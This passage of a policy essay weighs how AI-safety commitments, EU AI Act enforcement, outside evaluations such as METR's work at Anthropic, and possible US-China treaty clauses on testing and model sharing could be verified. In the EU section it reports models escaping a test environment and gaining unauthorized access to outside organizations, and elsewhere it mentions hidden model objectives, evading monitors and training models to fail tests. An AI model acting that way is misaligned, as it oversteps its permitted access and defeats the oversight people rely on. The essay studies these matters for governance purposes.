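Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, let outsiders test them, share information about risks and protect model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke these promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had met them. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80, and Apple scored lowest at 13.

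A few of the indicators show where the companies fell short.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 of 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing safety information | 16 of 16 |
| Share information about risks through such a forum | 7 of 16 |
| Test for every kind of risk the commitments list | 2 of 16 |
| Share information with the government | 2 of 16 |
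| Run a program to detect insider threats | 1 of 16 |

All sixteen companies got credit for participating in a forum because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements that let the institute test their models. This looks a lot like paper compliance, although the study can't prove it. Most of the promises did not require companies to publish anything, so a company with a good insider-threat program could have scored zero because it hadn't disclosed the program.

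Other scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they didn't make any. The wording was also vague. Two researchers scored each company independently from the same documents and agreed on only 76 percent of the scores before discussing the rest.

The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, the pledges may have changed little, which is the selection problem that Downs and colleagues described.

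At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made a second set of promises, agreeing to publish frameworks explaining which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do about them. Most companies published the frameworks, but the documents lacked substance. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ran from 8 to 35 percent, and a company that copied the best practice from every framework would have reached only 52 percent.

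### An accord with deadlines for hiring

The latest American promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies agreed on deadlines in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

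By 31 December 2026 each company should have an internal team to monitor model safety, an external auditor, and a published timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, listing the staff on its safety team, and announcing a timetable in a press release.

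Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the accord binding. Legal force would help with companies that hire no auditor. It would do less to prevent an auditor from spending two weeks on an audit that needs six months, unless the law also defined what the audit must involve.

The United States has a public testing center too, inside the Commerce Department. Its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story that raised concerns about the center's independence. Although this may be ordinary coordination, a Chinese official who received one of the center's certificates would have to wonder whether someone who wanted the model released had seen a draft first. American officials would presumably have the same doubt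 about a Chinese institute.

### Europe asks for documents

The European Union has gone further than anyone else in turning evaluation into law. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents and, if those are not enough, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3 percent of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

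The Commission first used these powers that same month, when it demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It had reason to ask, because OpenAI's models had just escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and a model Anthropic was testing had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations.

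OpenAI and Anthropic both gave the Commission documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Commission's AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

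That would put about six months between OpenAI's disclosure in July and the opening of a case, with any fine still to come. This is quick compared with the WTO's 29 months to a first penalty, but slow when a developer releases several models a year. Uuk (2026) noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that critics think the Commission is enforcing the Act too slowly and with too few people.

The legal obstacle may be more serious than the delay. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both escapes happened during tests. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess risks properly, but some lawyers doubt that the Act reaches that far. A treaty that required evaluation only before release would have the same gap, and would not cover the months when a laboratory uses a new model internally.

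The EU can question American laboratories only because they want European customers. The United States and China have much less of this power over each other, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China. An evaluation treaty between the two countries would have to rest on something other than the threat of losing customers.

### Could a second team repeat the test?

A good objection to the comparison with TRIPS is that AI evaluations can be repeated. A second institute can run the same test on the same model and demonstrate anything the first one missed, whereas nobody can rerun last year's police raids to see whether a better force would have caught more pirates.

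Governments already test AI models developed in other countries. American and British institutes both tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release in late 2024. In 2025 the American center tested models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and found that agents built on its most secure model were on average twelve times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. Because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the center didn't need Beijing's permission. China could dismiss the result as the work of a rival, but Chinese researchers could also download the model and check the result themselves.

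So for any model with public weights, the objection is largely right, and an evaluation duty is easier to check than a duty to raid markets. But most leading American models have secret weights, and how much a second team finds depends on what it can examine. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which four teams tried to identify the concealed goal a model had been trained to pursue. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed.

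A repeat test is also much better at proving danger than safety. If a second team gets a model to design a working cyberweapon, that shows the model can do it, but a failure could mean either that the model can't or that neither team tried hard enough. Newer models are generally harder to monitor, so finding nothing dangerous is less reassuring than it used to be.

The objection therefore limits the TRIPS comparison but doesn't refute it. It is hard for outsiders to prove the quality of an evaluation without access to the model, and rivals will be reluctant to give that access because an inspection can reveal too much.

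### What METR could see and what it could publish

In 2026 METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, with about as much access as any outsider has had. The study relates to one of the warning signs in Wagman's proposed pact, which is AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, though it did not test a particular model for dangerous abilities.

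Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

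METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its estimates from benchmark scores ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method of analysis. If a treaty required a pause once the rate of progress had doubled, two honest evaluators with the same data could disagree about whether a pause was required.

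Readers can't settle the question for themselves, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the material could "accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and METR had the right to disclose the redactions.

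That is a reasonable concern, and it would be stronger under a treaty that also covered a military rival's developers. A year earlier, METR (2025) had reviewed a different Anthropic report and found the redactions justified on balance. Secrecy does more harm when the redacted material contains most of the argument, as it did in 2026.

The access was still useful. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explained that an unpublished version gave a central estimate just under two and allowed that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but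 found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May METR (2026) had been more critical of an earlier report, which it thought did not adequately support its conclusion.

An outside evaluator can therefore find that a public summary is too confident and publish the criticism. But METR did this work at Anthropic's invitation, and few groups have the expertise to do it. METR has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and it gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. It depends on companies for access to their models, so if one of them stopped cooperating, METR could complain but couldn't compel the company to give it access.

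Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends the general arrangement on the grounds that some safety information would help malicious actors or competitors. The company therefore shows it to independent evaluators, who publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted the redactions as necessary to get a report at all, and suggested that Congress should see the full version.

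A committee with security clearances could work within one country but not between rivals, because no American laboratory will hand its training data to a Chinese committee. The evaluators would probably have to come from countries without a leading laboratory. Finland and Norway are leading an EU-supported, 22-country proposal for an international body to monitor AI safety, according to Uuk. Such a body might be able to recruit these evaluators, although both Washington and Beijing would worry about whom the evaluators talked to afterward.

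### Two certificates with the same wording

Suppose two states sign a treaty with this clause: "Each party shall effectively evaluate every covered model for dangerous capabilities before deployment, and certify that it poses no unacceptable risk." One danger they have in mind is a model that can take over a power station's controls. Each state's leading laboratory has a new model ready.

State A's institute has its laboratory switch off the safeguards that make the model refuse harmful requests. The institute then gives the model hacking tools and lets it attack a simulated power station 300 times over six weeks. State B's institute uses the public version, with safeguards on, and makes five attempts in an afternoon. No attempt succeeds in either country, and both institutes certify that they found no unacceptable risk.

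The two certificates look identical but support different conclusions. If a model succeeds in a fraction p of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. After 300 failures, State A can be 95 percent confident that its model succeeds less than 1 percent of the time. After five failures with the safeguards on, State B can be equally confident only that its model succeeds less than 45 percent of the time with them on.

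The clause also rewards State B for testing less. A government that wants its laboratory to win can run fewer attempts, which makes it less likely to get a bad result that it would have to suppress. Suppose each model would succeed in 2 percent of attempts under either institute's conditions, and that a single success would halt the release and cost the laboratory $200 million. Three hundred attempts would almost certainly produce a success, so the expected cost would be close to $200 million. Five attempts would have just under a 10 percent chance of producing one, so the expected cost would be about $19 million.

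More exact wording would help, up to a point.

| Treaty wording | What State B must do | What State A learns |
|---|---|---|
| "Effectively evaluate every covered model" | Nothing more | Nothing |
| "Publish the number of attempts, the tools allowed and the safeguards removed" | Admit to five attempts | The test was weak, but State B has broken no rule |
| "Make at least 300 attempts at each listed task with safeguards off, and keep full records" | Make the attempts, break the rule or forge the records | State B reports 300 attempts, which may or may not be true |
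| "Let a joint team repeat tasks of its choice on the certified version within 14 days" | Give outsiders controlled access | Whether the result holds up |

The second wording is the least burdensome way to expose the difference, and under the third, the difference is a breach. Only the fourth makes it possible to detect forged records. If the model really succeeds in 2 percent of attempts, a joint team that made 150 attempts would have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success.

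The team could test the model without seeing its weights by sending tasks to a machine inside the laboratory and receiving only the results. A digital fingerprint of the weights would confirm that this was the certified version. Someone independent would have to check the machine that produced the fingerprint, since the laboratory could otherwise substitute a safer model. The team would also need new tasks each time, because a laboratory that knew them in advance could train its model to fail them.

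Refusing a repeat test or withholding records should count as a breach in itself. Poorer members would need technical help to make 300 good attempts, but the United States and China could afford them.

### The prediction

If the United States and China agreed to a general duty to evaluate their models, each would very probably (about 90 percent) have a law, an institute and many issued certificates within two years. There is perhaps a 15 percent chance that, in the first three years, either institute would delay its own country's most capable model by a month or more over the developer's objections. Like the odds for a compute cap, these figures are judgments, and the second would be considerably higher if the treaty included joint repeat tests.

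The testing would also be uneven. Given their domestic interests, both governments would probably test thoroughly for abilities that frighten their own security agencies, such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping with biological weapons. They would probably examine models that a laboratory used only internally less closely, and might not give the institute access to military models at all.

The White House accord will provide an early test of part of this. If the pattern of the 2023 commitments holds, all six companies will name an auditor by the deadline or soon after, but by the end of 2027 no more than two will have published an audit detailed enough for another team to repeat its main tests. If four or more have done so, this prediction underestimates what voluntary promises can achieve, and probably what treaties can achieve as well.

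A better test would use models with known faults. A neutral team could train twenty models, give ten of them a hidden dangerous ability, and send all twenty to the American, Chinese and British institutes without revealing which were which. Medical laboratories already check their accuracy with similar blind samples. As in the trial for compute inspectors, the scoring should count false alarms as well as misses.

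An institute could do well on that exam and still go easy on a domestic company. To detect this, researchers could compare how many attempts each institute makes on domestic and foreign models of similar ability, and how often it removes the models' safeguards before testing. If the Chinese institute made 300 attempts on an American model and five on a Chinese one, or the American center did the reverse, lack of skill could not explain the difference.

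## What the record predicts for sharing models and technology

Compute limits and evaluations require governments to restrict their own companies. A government may want something in return, and access to AI is the obvious offer. TRIPS includes a similar promise in Article 66.2, which obliges developed members to give their companies and institutions incentives to transfer technology to LDCs, so that they can create "a sound and viable technological base".

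Governments neglected the article at first. *Least-developed countries, transfer of technology and the TRIPS Agreement*, a 2018 paper by WTO staff members Watal and Caminero, found that nobody raised it in the Council for TRIPS until September 1997, when Bangladesh mentioned it during a discussion of technical help. The article became a separate agenda item in December 1998. The council began requiring annual reports in 2003, eight years after TRIPS came into force.

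### What rich countries reported

Suerie Moon (2008), in *Does TRIPS Art. 66.2 Encourage Technology Transfer to LDCs?*, read all 56 reports that developed members filed from 1999 to 2007. For each program, she recorded which countries it was for, whether it was technical, and whether it passed on any skills, knowledge or equipment. Of the 292 programs described, only 90 specifically targeted LDC members of the WTO, and 64 of those (22 percent of the total) also involved technology transfer.

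Moon was generous about what counted as technology transfer. TRIPS doesn't define the term, and only five of the 22 reporting governments, counting the European Communities as one, had offered a definition. She adopted New Zealand's broad one and accepted scholarships, insurance for investors and even support for primary schools. Many programs still failed to qualify. Spain had reported giving a database of Spanish-language patents to Latin American countries, none of them LDCs. Ireland said that it was not involved in technology transfer, but that its aid for basic needs helped countries benefit from technology transferred by others.

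Moon expected governments to overstate their compliance. If they did, the figure of 64 is probably too high, but the effect on the share that qualifies is less clear, because a government that reports irrelevant aid raises the total and so lowers that share. Governments also left out programs that might have counted. Watal and Caminero found that Finland had not reported its development finance company's projects in several LDCs.

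Neither figure can show whether governments did more because of Article 66.2. Nobody had recorded what they were doing before 1995, and the reports gave funding figures for only half of the programs. Sweden was the only country to link a program explicitly to the article. In an update, *Meaningful Technology Transfer to LDCs* (2011), Moon found little evidence of significant incentives beyond business as usual and concluded that the reports did not work for monitoring compliance.

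In *Assessing Reporting Obligations under TRIPS Article 66.2*, Lidgard searched later reports for arrangements that would let an LDC produce modern goods, and found mostly general development aid. The EU's 103-page report for 2009 did not mention incentives for European companies. The United States reported more, including tax incentives and a planned partnership with Bridgestone/Firestone to revive Liberia's rubber industry.

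The reports became longer and better organized. The WTO (2023) counted more than 754 programs in the reports for 2018–2020, with every LDC member among the beneficiaries. *Reflection on the implementation of Decision on Implementation of Article 66.2* (Van Weelde, Wu and colleagues, 2023) sorted 708 programs from those years into fields that included intellectual property and social sciences as well as farming and medicine. But reporting more programs does not necessarily mean transferring more technology. According to Watal and Caminero, no LDC had told the council by late 2017 whether a reported program had worked, and LDCs' small delegations in Geneva lack the time to study the reports. This looks like paper compliance, this time by the rich countries.

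### "Private contracts and rights"

LDCs also asked on what terms companies had transferred technology. The European Communities replied in 2002 that they couldn't provide those terms because no public list of licences existed, know-how often moved informally, and much of the information was confidential. The LDC Group's *Proposal on the Implementation of Article 66.2* (2018) records that some developed members argued more broadly that governments could not easily ensure transfer because technology was the subject of "private contracts and rights".

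Article 66.2 requires governments to provide incentives for technology transfer, which they control. The LDC Group asked the TRIPS Council to agree on what counts as an incentive. In June 2018 it suggested vouchers for companies, tax exemptions, and licences for technology that governments had paid to develop, according to IP-Watch's *TRIPS Council Debates IP Improving Lives, Competition Law To Increase Medicines Access* (2018). Developed countries answered that transfer works better on voluntary terms, and the EU said that governments had to stay free to choose their own incentives. The following February, delegates were discussing whether each country should name a contact point, according to Scoop's *TRIPS Council launches new notification system, discusses incentives for technology transfer*.

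Companies did transfer technology when they stood to profit. Watal and Caminero describe an Indian generic drug maker that produced newer AIDS medicines in Uganda after India introduced drug patents, which Uganda, as a least developed country, did not have to grant. They also cite China, whose market was big enough that it could attract technology, or even force companies to hand it over, though no treaty required the transfer.

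Article 66.2 does badly on all four questions. Outsiders could not recognize a breach, because nobody had defined one. Few companies in rich countries were eager to supply Niger. LDCs had almost nothing to withhold except their own compliance with TRIPS, and when Moon wrote in 2008, none had filed a WTO complaint. In 2001 Zambia argued that LDCs without a technological base would need more time to apply the agreement, and LDCs later got it. The unequal-bargain view predicts this kind of response to a broken promise, though LDCs had other reasons for wanting an extension.

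### Four things a state could share

An AI treaty could require four kinds of sharing: access through an interface, model weights, know-how, and safety methods. With access through an interface, users send requests and receive answers, but the model stays on the developer's computers and the developer can cut them off. Anyone who receives the weights can run the model privately and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't get it back. Know-how is what engineers need to build the next model, such as how the developer chose the training data and which experiments failed. Safety methods are techniques for testing or monitoring a model or making it refuse dangerous requests, and a state could share them without sharing the model.

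| What a state shares | Could others see a breach? | Who at home gains from compliance? | What could others withhold? | How fast could they act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access through an interface | Yes, by using the model | Developers, if someone pays them | Payment, or access to their own models | The same day |
| Weights | Yes, though the owner might keep a better model back | Companies that build on the model | Later releases of their own | Within days, but the recipient keeps the weights |
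| Know-how | Hardly, because engineers can leave out the important part | Almost nobody | Their own know-how | Months |
| Safety methods | Partly, if they can try the method themselves | Security agencies that fear accidents abroad | Their own methods | Weeks or months |

Most proposals by governments and researchers to share the benefits of AI are aimed at poorer countries. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution that encourages countries to help developing states build their AI capacity. It is not binding and does not specify how much help countries should give. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes a firmer bargain, in which the United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely and stop outsiders from undercutting the arrangement. Under a similar bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty,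 states that renounce nuclear weapons are supposed to get help with civilian nuclear power.

A developer keeps more influence over a recipient by sharing access to a model than by handing over its weights. Suppose a model is worth $100 million to the recipient in its first year, and its annual value halves each year after that as newer models overtake it. With the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, the weights are worth about $182 million on the day the recipient gets them. A developer that instead offers access through an interface, one year at a time, has given away only $100 million by the end of the first year. If the recipient has broken its own promises by then, the developer can withhold further access.

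### When the recipient is a rival

Switzerland listed mango processing in Burkina Faso among the projects it had supported, and that posed no military risk to Switzerland. But if the United States and China shared AI models, each might use the other's to help with cyberattacks against it. Sharing would also give away the lead that American chip export controls are meant to protect.

The objection applies even to giving others access to a model, the mildest form of sharing. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic cites national security as its reason for withholding Claude from China and from Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. A treaty that required such access would have to overcome developers' policies as well as their government's.

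Handing over weights also makes cheating more tempting, because a rival could break or leave the treaty and keep using the model.

Sharing safety methods raises the fewest objections, because each country is better off if the other's models stay under control. In the 1960s, American officials similarly told the Soviet Union about the locks that prevent unauthorized people from setting off a nuclear weapon, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for both countries.

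Some safety methods are risky to share. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes the model more useful to an army, and a developer who knows how a monitor works can train a model to evade it. If a treaty simply called for an exchange of safety methods, each laboratory would be tempted to send only what it had already published, which would reveal nothing new but would be hard to distinguish from a sincere effort.

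### What free Chinese models change

Several Chinese companies release the weights of their models for anyone to download, and American companies use them. Cursor, which makes programming tools, used Moonshot's Kimi to help build a coding agent, and DoorDash gives Kimi some of its simpler work, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). The borrowing goes both ways, as Hsiao (2026) observes in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, and no treaty requires any of this.

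A promise to share a model is therefore worth only as much as the model's advantage over the best free one, so an old model that performs no better than a free Chinese one gives the recipient nothing new. Price matters too. Fortune reports that Anthropic's Fable costs $50 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Kimi K3 costs $15 and DeepSeek V4 costs 87 cents. If an American offer halved the price, Fable would still cost almost 29 times as much as DeepSeek's model.

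Free models help poor countries less than they seem to, because someone still has to provide the chips and electricity to run them. Companies can also stop releasing weights whenever they like. A state that joined a treaty might reasonably prefer a guaranteed service to a free model that may never get a newer version.

Chinese companies publish models for their own reasons and would probably have published many of them without a sharing duty, so these releases should not count as compliance with one. A duty that such releases could satisfy would change little about what companies share.

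### The dispute over training on a rival's outputs

American developers complain that Chinese companies are already distilling their models without permission, in secret and on a large scale. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions.

OpenAI made this accusation in a memo to a congressional committee in February 2026, according to testimony by Yusuf Mahmood (2026). The same month, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In an April memo, the White House accused mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, three American security agencies named six Chinese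 companies and said they had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). At the end of that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot by name, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

Publicity did not stop the alleged copying. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports Anthropic's later figures, which allow a rough comparison.

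| Company | Exchanges with Claude that Anthropic reported in February 2026 | Exchanges that it reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | More than 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | More than 23 million from May to July |
| Alibaba | Not among the companies named | More than 151 million from May to July |

Some of the increase may reflect better detection, and the periods differ. Technical defenses seem to have worked better than accusations. Anthropic said in October that, in early results, its new safeguards left distillers with 90 to 99 percent less data.

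Outsiders can't check most of this because the logs are private. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, evidence from other firms. It also competes with the companies it accuses, and supports chip export controls, which it says the findings justify. The counts measure queries to Claude, not how much the Chinese models improved as a result. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that when American officials accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 this way, researchers pointed to a lack of evidence.

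China's Ministry of Commerce denied that the companies had distilled American models but also argued that distillation is widespread in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, 2026). Beijing then accused American companies of training on Chinese models (Deccan Chronicle, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*, 2026). After the September advisory, the ministry called the American claims groundless, complained of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on the claims (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

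The charge of a double standard is partly fair, because an American company, Thinking Machines, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for one of its models. But Moonshot had released Kimi K2.5 openly, whereas Anthropic bars Chinese companies from using Claude, so the dispute is about consent rather than the technique, which is much the same in both cases.

TRIPS protects trade secrets, but it does not clearly settle whether that protection covers a model's output. Ordinary answers go to millions of customers, so they are hard to call secret. The hidden reasoning behind an answer might qualify, and Anthropic says that Moonshot tried to reconstruct it. No WTO panel has ruled on the question.

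An AI treaty with a sharing duty would have to specify whether recipients may use a shared model's outputs as training data. If China got lawful access to an American model, its companies could collect that data without creating fake accounts. The treaty could forbid this, or permit it for particular older models in return for a fee, much as a compulsory licence under TRIPS requires payment to the patent owner. If the treaty didn't address the question, its parties would dispute it. A state that can already take much of what it wants also has less reason to accept limits in exchange for access.

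### A clause that recipients could check

A workable clause would start by giving states without leading laboratories access to models through an interface. The two rivals, the United States and China, would share only safety methods with each other. Annex A in the draft below would list these two countries, and Annex B would list recipients that accept the treaty's limits.

| Draft text | Gap in Article 66.2 that it closes |
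|---|---|
| "Each Annex A state shall give every Annex B state access, through an interface, to a model made by one of its developers." | Nobody listed which states had to give, and many programs were for countries other than LDCs |
| "The model shall score at least 90 percent as high as that developer's best public model on the tests in Annex C." | "Technology" could mean almost anything |
| "Each recipient shall get 20 billion output tokens a month free of charge, in addition to any access it had before." | There was no required amount and no baseline |
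| "If no developer donates the access, the government shall buy it." | Governments could reply that companies own the technology |
| "Recipients shall test the service every month with tasks of their own and publish the results." | Givers judged their own compliance |
| "Each Annex A state shall deposit the price of a year's access in advance. Recipients may draw on it within 30 days of a missed month." | There was no deadline and no automatic penalty |
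| "The United States and China shall give each other the safety methods in Annex D, in enough detail to reproduce the results on an openly released model." | Nobody could tell whether a transfer had worked |

At Fable's list price, 20 billion tokens a month would cost $1 million per recipient, or $480 million a year for 40 recipients. At Kimi K3's price, the yearly total would be $144 million. Serving the tokens should cost developers less than the list price.

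The monthly test is meant to catch a developer that quietly substitutes a cheaper model. Suppose the promised model gets 90 percent of a recipient's tasks right and the substitute gets 80 percent. With 500 new tasks and a pass mark of 86 percent, the promised model would fail less than once in 100 months, while the substitute would almost never pass. The recipient would have to mix the test tasks in with its ordinary requests so that the developer couldn't send only the test tasks to the better model.

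The treaty would also need a security rule, which Article 66.2 did not need. A recipient should lose access if it uses the shared model for cyberattacks or trains its own model on the shared model's answers without permission. A neutral panel should have to confirm each accusation within 14 days, because otherwise a provider could escape its duty to share just by accusing the recipient.

This clause measures what is easy to count, which may not be what recipients value most. LDCs surveyed by the WTO in 2021 and 2022 said they most valued joint research funded by governments. Free tokens do little for a country that has few programmers and an unreliable power supply. The clause could also lead to long arguments over the tests in Annex C, which developers could train their models to pass.

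### The prediction

If a treaty says only that leading countries "shall promote access to AI and share its benefits", there is roughly a 90 percent chance that both the United States and China would report dozens of programs within three years. There is perhaps a 20 percent chance that most of those programs would be new and specific to the promised recipients. Under the measurable clause, there is about a 60 percent chance that both countries would provide the full service in at least 30 of the first 36 months, mainly because their developers would be paid for it.

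The rivals would share much less with each other. Even if a treaty required it, the chance that either would hand over the weights of its most capable model in the first three years is below 5 percent. They would more likely than not exchange some methods for testing models, but most of the material would already be public. These odds are based on less evidence than those for compute, because Article 66.2 never obliged a country to strengthen a military rival.

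Before governments sign a treaty, researchers could list all the AI assistance that the United States and China already give, then repeat the count three years later using the same definition. This would give them the baseline that Moon lacked. They should do the same for a few rich countries that don't promise assistance. If assistance grew only from the countries that promised it, the promise probably had some effect.

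A smaller test could come sooner if the two countries exchange testing practices, as Bessent expects. Each side could publish the titles of the documents it received, and researchers could check how many were already public. If more than half were not, and the receiving country's engineers could reproduce the methods in them, the forecast about safety methods would be too pessimistic.
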